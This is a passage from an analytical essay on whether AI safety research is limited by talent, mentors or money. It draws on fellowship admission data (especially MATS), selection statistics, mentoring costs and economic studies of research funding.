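A shortage of experienced people is a more plausible limit. In April, Hazell said the scarcest people were those with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others, set strategy and build teams. Muehlhauser disagreed that grantmakers need to be so senior, and pointed to four people he had hired during or soon after their studies who were soon directing large sums in grants. One commenter said all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But Muehlhauser can hire only so many people like that before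 he needs more managers. Research teams face the same limit when they have too few people to supervise juniors.

Much of what people call a vetting constraint in grantmaking is a shortage of experienced people, though not all of it, since Coefficient sped up its grants a great deal by changing its procedures. Repeated tests, vague adverts and unanswered messages waste the time of people already in the field, and hiring another senior researcher wouldn't fix them. But fixing them would do little for a junior researcher if no supervisor has a free place.

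Projects funded by new grants also need supervisors. In the earlier model, a research project cost $250,000 a year and took a quarter of a mentor's time. At that rate, $30 million would fund 120 projects for a year, and they would need 30 mentors. If experienced researchers are as scarce as employers say, most of those 30 already have other work. Coefficient Giving hopes to find founders among the staff of AI companies, because it thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects. Those who leave a company's safety team will stop supervising people there, so the field will gain less than one would expect from the size of the grants.

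## Are good applicants being turned away?

Some people hold a broad version of the talent view, that good people are rare at every level and not only among mentors. If they are right, fellowships mostly turn away applicants who would have done badly. If the shortage is instead of mentors, money or good matching, fellowships would be rejecting many good junior applicants.

### Admission rates and empty places

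Paid, full-time fellowships mostly admit 1–6% of applicants. Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, admits around 3% and says similar programmes admit 1–5%. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The figures for SPAR and ERA come from *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), whose author was an applicant and knew some of the figures only by hearsay.

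| Fellowship | Admission rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, autumn 2025 (part-time, online, unpaid) | About 18% | Applicant's report |
| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship, 2026 | 5.8% | 14 of 240 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 of 2,203 |
| Pivotal, 2026 | About 3% | Pivotal's estimate |
| ERA, winter 2026 | About 1% | Applicant's report |

Some people rejected by one programme enter the field through another. If admissions decisions were independent, someone who applied to seven programmes that each admit 4% of applicants would have a 25% chance of at least one offer. The applicant who reported the SPAR and ERA rates got an offer from Astra but not from MATS, with the same references and the same perfect score on MATS's coding test. This is one case, and Astra also set its own tests, but it shows that two similar programmes can disagree about the same person.

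According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few governance programmes with plenty of applicants. Żurek based this on her own study of fellowships, which her article still listed as "coming soon" in August 2026, so nobody else can check how many programmes she means or how many places they leave empty.

If she is right, a lack of money isn't stopping those programmes from filling the places they already have. It is less clear that good applicants are rare, because "capacity" might mean desks and stipends rather than mentors with time to spare. A programme that leaves a place empty has also decided, based on an application, that its best rejected applicant would not be worth a mentor's time.

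Pivotal's experience, by contrast, suggests that promising juniors are not generally scarce. The programme grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In the comments on *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, its guide for applicants, Pivotal said that the last person admitted seemed about as good as before. If so, either Pivotal had been turning away good people or the number of good applicants more than doubled in a year. However, a programme is not a neutral judge of whether its own standards have slipped.

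### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed public data on fellowship admissions come from MATS. An unsigned analysis that MATS (2026) generated on 10 May covers five cohorts, including the one about to start that summer. Its written summaries sometimes disagree with its tables, and the tables are probably the safer guide. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS counted:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
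|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36% |
| Got as far as a work test, interview or similar | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model graded applicants in the first two rounds. The first round removed only people who clearly fell short, while the second stopped 1,187, or about 60% of those still in the running. For the Empirical track, which most applicants chose, the second round produced a composite score:

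composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based 50% of the technical execution score on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant.

Suppose our physics graduate had applied that summer, with each part marked out of 4. She gets 4 for research skills, software and mathematics, 2 for machine-learning engineering and 3 for soft skills. Her technical score is 3. If MATS considers her research distant, it lowers her research score from 4 to 2.4, and her composite is 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.7. She would have scored 3.5 with an equally good research record in machine learning. The discount may be sensible, since she would have only 12 weeks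 to produce something. But MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, and this rule makes it harder for some of them to reach a mentor.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares these scores with mentors' decisions using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher composite than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across all 1,683 applicants who chose the Empirical track, the AUC was 0.82, but this is inflated because most low scorers never reached a mentor. Among applicants who did reach one, it was 0.68, so the composite was useful but mentors often disagreed with it.

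Some low scorers got through, because MATS made exceptions and people could qualify in more than one track. That makes it possible to see how mentors treated applicants whom a strict cut-off would have removed. MATS gives percentages for each fifth of the Empirical applicants, which work out at roughly these numbers of people:

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked | Ranked, of those who reached mentors |
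|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Top fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

If mentors had ranked the stopped applicants at the same rate as the others in their fifth, they would have ranked about 80 of them, on top of the 147 applicants they did rank. The real number is probably lower, because the exceptions presumably went to people with something else in their favour, and mentors with twice as many applications might have been choosier. Still, the composite probably removed some people whom a mentor would have wanted.

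The number of Empirical applicants who reached mentors is uncertain. The table uses 791, but MATS's funnel page gives 638, and its overview says that roughly the top 600 advanced. The pages seem to define the stage differently, one by the furthest stage on record and the other by whether an applicant had applied to any stream. Mentors ranked 19% of the Empirical applicants who reached them if the count is 791, and 23% if it is 638.

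The waiting list is more direct evidence. At least one stream ranked each of the 63 people on it, and none of them got an offer in the main round. A mentor may rank people as a fallback, so they weren't necessarily all good enough. But a third of the people whom mentors ranked had no place, and the proportion was higher in some tracks. Streams ranked 75 applicants who had chosen Theory, and only 36 of them got offers, compared with 107 of the 147 who had chosen Empirical. (Many people chose both.)

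### Why a coding test predicted admission but not performance

MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows, so it can compare applications with those ratings. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 cohort in May, but MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three earlier cohorts that took the same commercial coding test. The test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, which are not clearly different from zero with only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort.

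Reviewers could see the score, so the test may have predicted admission partly because they used it. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but the correlations cover only people who got in, so they are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look.

Suppose coding and research skill are unrelated among applicants, MATS admits the top 5.7% on the sum of the two, and a fellow's performance depends on both, with coding counting three quarters as much as research skill. Among all applicants, coding would have a correlation of about 0.6 with performance. Among the fellows, the correlation would be almost exactly zero, because weak coders would get in only if they were excellent researchers, and so would do as well as the strong coders. A test can therefore be very useful for choosing fellows even if its scores don't predict performance among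 the fellows it helped to choose.

The applicant with the perfect score knew of people who had got in with 480 or 500 out of 600, below the applicant average of 540. Presumably they were strong in other ways. Another possible explanation is that the test measures something that matters little for research, and the MATS data can't separate the two. MATS used a different coding test in summer 2026, and its *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the coding score added almost nothing to the composite's prediction of rankings. A test of research taste added the most, raising the AUC from about 0.63 to 0.68, but even that gain could have been due to chance.

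The same problem affects MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which considers several parts of the application together. In three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each, the application accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings (R²). MATS summarises this as less than 25%, though two of the three figures are higher.

With so few fellows, a regression will fit some of the variation by chance. MATS seems to have used about five features for the first cohort and nine for the other two. Replacing those features with random numbers would give an average R² of roughly 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 for the three cohorts. The first cohort's result is therefore no better than random numbers would give, and the other two overstate how much the application predicted among fellows.

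### Why the fellows' ratings understate accuracy

Luck inflates R², but two other effects reduce it, and they may well be larger.

The first is range restriction. If a programme admits only people with high scores, its fellows' scores are all similar, and the small differences between them can't predict much about their performance. Suppose the correlation between score and performance among all applicants is 0.5, and the programme admits the top 5.7% by score. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to about 0.21, and R² falls from 0.25 to under 0.05.

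The second is noise in the ratings. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four ratings mostly rise and fall together. MATS found that a single factor explained 60–70% of their variation, and attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression affects every rating. Most mentors also have only one or two fellows, so a low rating might reflect a strict mentor. If 60% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in performance, the correlation of 0.21 drops further, to about 0.16, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a cohort of 60.

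A selection process with a correlation of 0.5 could therefore look almost worthless in data on fellows. The example somewhat exaggerates the effect for MATS, because mentors also used interviews and work tests, and fellows' application scores varied more than they would have under a strict cut-off. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has a similar limitation. It found almost no relationship between the composite and a separate take-home test, but only 87 people took the test, and most of them already had high composites.

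Range restriction doesn't always fully explain why application scores fail to predict performance. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that scores didn't predict how people did in an introductory fellowship on effective altruism run by Yale EA, a student group. The group interviewed 37 and 40 people for about 15 places in two of its cohorts, but admitted most applicants in the spring cohorts. Range restriction was therefore weaker in the spring cohorts, though 22 interviews in each provided very little data.

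Ratings are also a poor measure of whether selection has improved over time. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between about 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. MATS infers that the applicant pool, rather than the selection method, probably sets the limit on quality. But mentors probably judge fellows partly against other fellows, so the average could stay the same even if everyone got better. The share of fellows rated at least 8 did rise, to 40% in the first cohort with some central review from 22–33% in the three before it. Better selection, more generous ratings or chance could explain the increase.

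### How many of the best applicants get in

There is no good estimate of how accurately MATS selects people, but 0.5 is a reasonable correlation to try. Suppose that selection scores and true ability each follow a normal distribution, and MATS makes offers to the top 126 of 2,203 applicants by score. "True ability" means how well someone would do as a fellow, whether or not anyone can observe it. The cut-off for the top 5.7% is 1.58 standard deviations above the average, so the share of the best 126 who get offers is:

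P(score > 1.58 and ability > 1.58) / 0.057

With a correlation of 0.5, the top part is 0.0146, and the answer is about 26%. The result for other correlations is:

| Correlation between score and ability | Best 126 applicants who get an offer | Best 126 who don't | Average ability of those with offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 (15%) | 107 | 0.6 standard deviations above the pool's average |
| 0.5 | 32 (26%) | 94 | 1.0 |
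| 0.7 | 51 (40%) | 75 | 1.4 |

Even a fairly good selection process turns away most of the best applicants. With a correlation of 0.5, about 285 of the rejected applicants would do better than the average fellow.

MATS can choose well and still turn away good applicants, because nobody knows which 285 of the 2,077 it rejects are the good ones. The 126 people with offers are one standard deviation above the average applicant, and a rejected applicant picked at random would be slightly below average. If MATS doubled its places, it could take the next 126 people by score. They would be about 0.7 standard deviations above average, and just over a third of them would do better than the average current fellow.

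Applying to several programmes helps the best applicants a lot. Someone in the true top group has a 26% chance of an offer from one programme like this, and a 70% chance of at least one offer from four if the programmes make independent mistakes. The real figure is probably lower than 70%, because the programmes see the same CV and often the same references. A good applicant who gives up after one or two rejections has a much worse chance.

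These numbers depend on how ability is distributed. Someone who holds the broad talent view might argue that research ability is far more unequal than a normal distribution allows, with a few people worth more than all the rest. In that case, the 285 might be only slightly better than the average fellow and not worth a mentor's time, but missing 94 of the best 126 would be a serious loss. It should be worth spending more to find the best people if they are more valuable.

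### Who pays to discover talent

Someone has to hire an unproven researcher before knowing how good they are. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) explains why employers may do this too rarely. In its model, people reveal their talent only by working, and every employer can then see it. Newcomers can't afford to pay for their own trial, and can't commit to staying at a low salary if they turn out to be stars.

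Suppose a trial costs $60,000 and one newcomer in ten turns out to be worth an extra $1 million over the next few years. Ten trials cost $600,000, so the field gains $400,000 overall. But other employers will now compete for that person. If her pay rises by $700,000, the employer that ran the trials gets back only $300,000 of the $600,000 it spent. It does better to keep someone it already knows is adequate. Terviö concluded that such an industry employs too many mediocre people and pays its known stars too much, because it has tried out too few newcomers to find more stars.

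High pay for experienced researchers is therefore weaker evidence that talent is scarce than it seems. Pay could also be high because employers don't look for capable people they don't already know. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, since known talent is scarce in both cases.

Philanthropy solves part of Terviö's problem, because a funder that cares about the whole field doesn't mind if a fellow it paid for goes to work for somebody else. A 12-week technical place at MATS costs around $60,000 in stipend and computing if the fellow uses the full budget, plus housing, and the funder doesn't need to earn that back. But mentors still choose whom to take. A bad choice wastes months of their supervision, and most of the benefit of finding an unusual talent goes to other people. Mentors therefore have some reason to prefer a safe applicant to a risky one who might be brilliant,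 and to leave a place empty when nobody looks safe.

There is experimental evidence that trials can help people who would otherwise go unnoticed. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours on an online marketplace. She hired 952 of the 3,767 applicants at random and publicly evaluated their work. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she had hired earned roughly three times as much as similar applicants she hadn't. More detailed evaluations also improved workers' later employment. Some of the gains must have come at the expense of other workers on the site, but she estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the cost.

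Pallais chose at random, so the difference can't come from her having picked better people. But ten hours of data entry is very different from a research fellowship. An employer can tell quickly whether someone types accurately, while some of the employers that MATS interviewed thought three months was too short to judge a researcher. Each trial in AI safety also uses a mentor's time, which is far scarcer than the money Pallais spent. Her result makes it more likely that AI safety has undiscovered talent, but it can't show how much the field should spend to find it.

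### What happens to people who get in

Most fellows stay in the field. The share is 75% for MATS, around 80% for alumni of nine fellowships (Clay, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*), and over 80% for Astra's first cohort (Constellation, *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*).

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Clay could find only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who have left the field are less likely to do, and he judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. A 2025 MATS survey with 123 voluntary respondents gives an idea of how large the bias can be. In every cohort for which MATS gave separate figures, at least 83% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS reports 75% for its alumni in general, though the two definitions may differ.

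What counts as AI safety is also debatable. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, three alumni said they worked on making AI more capable, and one described their job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic.

Even a perfect count of the fellows who stayed in AI safety wouldn't show how much the fellowship had helped, because fellowships choose people who are already likely to succeed and want to work in the field. If 60% of near-miss applicants also ended up there, a fellowship with 75% retention would have added only 15 percentage points. If 20% did, it would have added 55 points, and rejecting a good applicant would have made them much less likely to work in the field.

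Medicine has a better comparison. During the Vietnam War, young doctors could do their national service by spending a few years in research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975. It compared those who took part with applicants who passed the first screening but didn't get in, adjusting for differences in their records. The participants were twice as likely to take a research post after training, and over their careers they published more and received more citations and grants.

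The NIH may have picked the more promising candidates for reasons not in the records, so selection could still explain some of the difference. The programme was also much longer than a fellowship, though the gap is smaller for MATS with an extension. If the comparison is even roughly right, many of the doctors who just missed out could have become researchers and didn't. That would be a large loss for a field that wants more researchers, and retention figures for the people who got in wouldn't measure it.

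Fellowships may also help by making people easier to hire. When MATS asked alumni what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A rejected applicant may be just as able as a fellow but have no one employers trust to vouch for them.

### Following the people who just missed

No AI safety fellowship seems to have published a study of what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected, although some know who they are. MATS has a waiting list, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes how ML4Good, which runs introductory training courses, sends these applicants a different letter from the one it sends to others it rejects. MATS also found that people who apply again do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them pass the early stages. They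 may have improved since their first attempt, or MATS may have been wrong to reject some of them, but nobody has measured how much of the difference each explains.

The cheapest study would be to check, two years later, how many of the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list were working in AI safety. If most of the 63 were, the rejections would have done less harm than they seem to. If few were, the result would be harder to interpret, because mentors had ranked the people with offers higher. A difference between the groups could come from the fellowship, from their ability or from both.

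A lottery would remove most of that problem. MATS could fill 100 of its 120 places as it does now and draw the other 20 at random from 60 applicants whom mentors find hard to tell apart. Mentors would give up little, since they have no strong preference among those 60. MATS already reviews research plans and posters double-blind when it decides on extensions, so the same reviewers could compare the lottery winners with the other fellows without knowing who had been chosen by lottery. If the winners did about as well as the others, MATS could be fairly confident that it was turning away good applicants.

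Following both winners and losers would also show what the fellowship adds. Three cohorts a year would give MATS 60 winners and 120 losers annually, enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who go on to work in the field, such as 75% against 55%. Detecting a 15-point difference would take nearly two years of lotteries. Some losers would get into Astra or another fellowship instead, which would make the effect look smaller, so MATS would need to record where else they went.

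## Can money buy more supervision and more research?

If MATS found that it was turning away good applicants, it would still need people to supervise them before it could admit them. More money would add few mentors for several years if talent is the limit, because training a mentor takes that long. But if funding is the limit, plenty of people could already supervise or do research if someone paid for it.

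### More willing mentors than places

The best evidence against a shortage of mentors comes from MATS. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80 fellows.

To choose among the 87 mentor applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 had time. The advisers came from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers. They rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas, and suggested how many fellows each should have. The median applicant got four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and added some between 5 and 7 for variety. It ended with 38 mentors and 77 fellows. It missed its target of 80 fellows because some mentors took fewer than it offered them, and it added fewer other mentors than it hoped.

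MATS continued to receive more mentor applications than it accepted. According to its *Summer 2025* page, it received 115 for that cohort and accepted about half. For winter 2026, MATS reports accepting 27%.

| Cohort | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Not published | 23 | 63 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
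| Summer 2026 | Not published | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

Some applicants who were willing to mentor may not have been good at it, and the advisers clearly thought some much better than others. But MATS set its cut-offs partly to end up with 80 fellows, so a score of 6 doesn't mean that someone would have been a bad mentor. With money for 120 places, MATS would presumably have set the cut-offs lower.

The advisers were also judging research directions as much as skill at mentoring. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control, but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability. It had said after the previous winter's cohort that it wanted interpretability to dominate less, so some of the 17 it rejected in that field may have lost out because of their subject. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd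 said that the selection committee had grown to between 20 and 40 people and tended to give governance researchers low ratings. He thinks good governance research is harder to do. People who run established research programmes may also prefer proposals that resemble their own. MATS shares this worry, so it makes some picks for diversity.

So a good part of the surplus was probably usable. If even a third of the 146 unfilled requests came from mentors about as good as the weakest ones it accepted, MATS could have taken nearly 50 more fellows, an increase of over 60%.

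But employers still say they can't find supervisors. The most likely explanation is that supervising a fellow is a much smaller job than supervising an employee. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or 20 hours over ten weeks. MATS finds the fellow and covers their housing and office. An employee needs supervision all year, and the employer can't expect them to leave after ten weeks if things go badly. So the field can have more people willing to mentor for a summer than it needs and still lack people who can supervise permanent staff.

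Mentoring also takes time from mentors' own research, even when they are willing to do it. In the same cohort, 95% of mentors told MATS that time spent on an additional fellow would come out of their own projects. In its retrospective on that cohort, MATS said it was limited both by money, since it couldn't admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, and by mentors' time. These limits can coexist because more money would have filled the places mentors were offering, but each additional fellow would have taken some of a senior researcher's time away from their own work.

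### Whether quality fell as cohorts grew

MATS nearly doubled in size between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026. If good mentors or good fellows had been scarce, quality should have dropped.

The published figures show little sign of this. Mentors' average ratings of their fellows held steady, though a mentor may judge fellows against one another. Fellows rated the programme 9.2 out of 10 in winter 2023–24, and MATS quoted 9.4 when recruiting for summer 2026. The number of applicants rose from 429 in winter 2023–24 to 2,210 in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. That is a fivefold increase, while the number of places doubled, so MATS could expand and still become more selective.

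Some people who have followed MATS for years think the typical fellow has got worse. They complain that many fellows are good at machine learning but can't say much about why AI might be dangerous, and that projects have become shallower. MATS replies that its mentors increasingly want people who can run experiments well. The two sides disagree mainly about what makes a good researcher, and mentors' ratings can't settle that because the mentors themselves asked for experimental skill.

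### Getting more from each mentor

MATS's research managers are the most direct attempt to make mentors' time go further. The idea came from a trial in autumn 2023 with one mentor, Ethan Perez of Anthropic. A MATS staff member met each of his fellows weekly, asked about progress and obstacles, and sent him a summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins.

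Mentors in general benefited less from research managers. When MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor valued the help at $3,000 and estimated that it had saved four productive hours and let them get 10% more done. Taking on another fellow would have required about 20 hours, five times what the median mentor saved. The median fellow reported gaining ten hours and valued the help at $1,000. Research managers seem worth paying for, but on these figures they improve existing projects more than they add new ones. The claim that a manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more researchers is about a different job, that of a full-time manager with authority over staff.

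A second approach is to give each mentor more fellows, and there is good evidence on this from outside the field. In 1933 the Nazi government began to expel Jewish and politically suspect professors from German universities. Some mathematics departments, such as Göttingen's, lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compares how doctoral students fared in each. The expulsions had nothing to do with how promising the students were, so this is a fairer test than comparing good departments with bad ones.

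Waldinger found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and their chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. He found no clear effect from the number of students per professor.

If fellowships work the same way, it would be better to give the best mentors more fellows than to add weaker mentors. MATS has instead gone from 2.7 fellows per mentor to 1.2. The real drop is smaller, because many of the 100 mentors share fellows. In the large group that includes Anthropic's mentors, for example, several researchers may advise on the same project. MATS would give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a new mentor a first, but it thought a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

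Waldinger's result may not fully apply to fellowships. The students he studied spent years in a department and could learn from everyone there, while a fellow has 12 weeks and depends heavily on one or two people. A pure mathematician can also work alone for longer than someone whose experiments often break. Still, his result suggests that funders should worry more about who the mentors are than about exactly how many fellows each one has.

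Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, has found a way to teach many people at once. In winter 2023–24 he took 30 people into a month-long online course. At first they watched him do research, read papers together and programmed in pairs. They then spent two weeks on a research project in pairs, and he chose ten to continue, based mainly on that work. The summer 2026 course ran for five weeks and had places for about 32 people, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mathematics mailing list. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview people from the course whom Nanda couldn't take.

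MATS paid 24 of Nanda's trainees $4,800 each in 2023, or about $115,000 in all. That came to roughly $11,500 per person selected, and it let him see all the candidates do research before choosing. This is much cheaper than giving everyone a full fellowship, and it reduces the risk of wasting months on a bad choice. Fifteen more people took part without a stipend because there was no money for them. But few senior researchers have both the reputation to attract dozens of good trainees and the wish to spend a month teaching them.

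Longer extensions also save mentors' time, because fellows need less help as they learn. MATS says mentors usually give support less often during the extension. If a mentor gives two hours a week for the first 12 weeks and one hour a week for the next nine months, each hour of mentoring in the extension supports twice as much research. MATS reports that 94% of the summer 2024 fellows who went on to the extension had a publication by 2026, compared with 62% of those who didn't. Some of that gap must come from selection, since fellows need their mentor's endorsement to continue.

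The drawback of extensions is that a mentor's earlier fellows are still there when the new ones arrive. Suppose a mentor takes one fellow in each of the three cohorts a year, and three quarters of them stay for nine more months. The mentor would average about 2.4 fellows at a time. A mentor who can supervise only two would have to skip some cohorts, so longer extensions partly replace places for new fellows.

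Funders could also pay senior researchers to mentor. At $500 an hour, 24 hours of mentoring over a 12-week fellowship would cost $12,000. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an early article on the subject, similarly argued that internships reduce the output of the people who run them, so organisations won't offer enough internships unless funders pay specifically for them.

Paying mentors an extra $12,000 might work for researchers at small nonprofits or universities. But the mentors MATS surveyed mostly mentioned helping new researchers, gaining experience and advancing AI safety as the benefits of mentoring, and $12,000 would mean little to someone at an AI company with millions of dollars in shares. Paying for an assistant or a manager to take over mentors' other duties would probably free more of their time.

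### What another fellow costs

MATS publishes its stipends and computing budgets, so we can work out the direct cost of a place. In the table, we assume that fellows spend their whole computing budget, and we count 12 weeks as 2.8 months where amounts are set by the month.

| Cohort | Stipend | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 (10 weeks) | $11,500 | $18,500 | $30,000 |
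| Winter 2027, non-technical | $18,000 | $22,000 | $40,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | $18,000 | $44,000 | $62,000 |
| Summer 2027 | $19,200 | $24,000 | $43,200 |

The winter 2027 figures use MATS's upper limits, so the average fellow probably costs less. A technical place can now cost more than twice as much as it did in summer 2026, and most of the increase is for computing. A funder with $10 million could have paid for 370 places on the summer 2026 terms, but only about 160 technical places on the winter 2027 terms.

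These figures leave out housing, meals, travel, offices, research managers, selection, mentors' time and the extension. If three quarters of fellows stay on for an average of nine months at $7,680 a month, the extension adds about $52,000 per fellow in stipends alone. A technical fellow would then cost about $114,000 before overheads.

The cost of adding a researcher to the field is higher still, because some fellows would have joined it anyway. If a fellowship raises the chance that someone works in AI safety by 55 percentage points, each additional researcher costs about $210,000. If it raises the chance by 15 points, the cost is about $760,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true effect. Part of the money also pays for research done during the fellowship, so not all of it is a training cost.

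Price affects which input a funder should buy. In the earlier invented example, juniors were the best buy at $50,000 each. At $114,000 each, a million dollars spent on juniors would add 1.4 projects, slightly fewer than the 1.6 from spending it on attracting a mentor.

For winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 so that it could accept about 18 more fellows. Former fellows had said they would have come for $2,160 a month on average, and 35% said they would have come for nothing, but the survey couldn't include people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. MATS now pays $6,400 a month and turns away nearly everyone who applies. This makes sense if places with mentors are scarce and a higher stipend attracts better people to fill them. If money were the main limit, MATS would do better to pay less and take more fellows.

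### How research has responded to money elsewhere

Economists have studied what large funding increases bought in other fields. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of any increase in US government spending on research and development went into higher pay for existing scientists, especially in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. This happened because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of trained scientists can't rise quickly. Estimates that ignored the pay rises could overstate the effect of public money on research by 30–50%. Private firms also had to pay more for the same people, so some of them did less research.

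How much of the money turns into pay depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Call it ε, and suppose a funder multiplies its spending on researchers' salaries by g. Spending is pay times the number of researchers, so:

number of researchers rises by a factor of g^(ε/(1+ε))

pay rises by a factor of g^(1/(1+ε))

If the funder doubles its spending, the results are:

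| Elasticity of supply | Increase in researchers | Increase in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

AI safety probably has all three situations at once. Fellowships have so many applicants that a funder could double the number of juniors without raising pay. Supervisors are much closer to the first row, at least for a few years. A nonprofit may easily attract supervisors by paying more, but if they come from another safety organisation, the supply of supervisors to the field is less elastic than the supply to that nonprofit.

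Some of the extra money is already going into higher pay. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries, and it was considering making its own pay more competitive because some of the people it wanted to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026)). Higher pay may keep people in safety research who would otherwise move to capabilities work, and over time it should attract more newcomers. But a funder that doubles its budget shouldn't expect twice as much research, because some of the increase may go to paying the same people more.

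The speed of a funding increase also matters. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003, then let it fall in real terms. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that universities expanded their laboratories and took on more junior researchers while the budget was rising. When the increases stopped, many more people were competing for grants, and young scientists had an especially hard time starting their own laboratories.

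New grants can slump after a budget increase even if the budget never falls, because grants last several years. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes 25 new grants annually, each paying $1 million a year for four years. If its budget jumps to $200 million, it still has 75 old grants to pay for, so it can make 125 new ones. The next year it has 175 existing grants to pay for and can make only 25 new ones. People who trained because of the boom then find one fifth as many new grants as the year before. The NIH budget rose over five years rather than overnight, so the swing was less extreme.

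Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing faster than the NIH's did, and should roughly triple in 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving often commits money for several years. It gave Redwood Research more than $70 million for two years, and gave $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and is roughly tripling its capacity. These commitments protect grantees from suddenly losing funding next year. But many of the big 2026 grants will run out in 2028 and 2029, so several large organisations will need new money at about the same time, possibly when donors have less to give. Coefficient is giving now partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, and it wants them to be ready for other donors' money. If that money doesn't arrive, preparing for it will have made the shortfall worse.

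Money can also attract experienced researchers who work on other topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH calls for proposals on particular topics to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch, and found that even a small change of topic required a substantial amount. Scientists who switch lose some of the value of the knowledge, equipment and contacts they have built up. However, those who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive than average, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

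This suggests that AI safety funders can recruit established scientists if they pay well, and that people whose work is already close to AI safety will be the cheapest to recruit. A machine-learning professor who studies how models fail might need only a modest grant. A biologist would need much more, and a junior biologist might be easier to recruit than a senior one, who has more to lose.

### What calls for proposals have brought in

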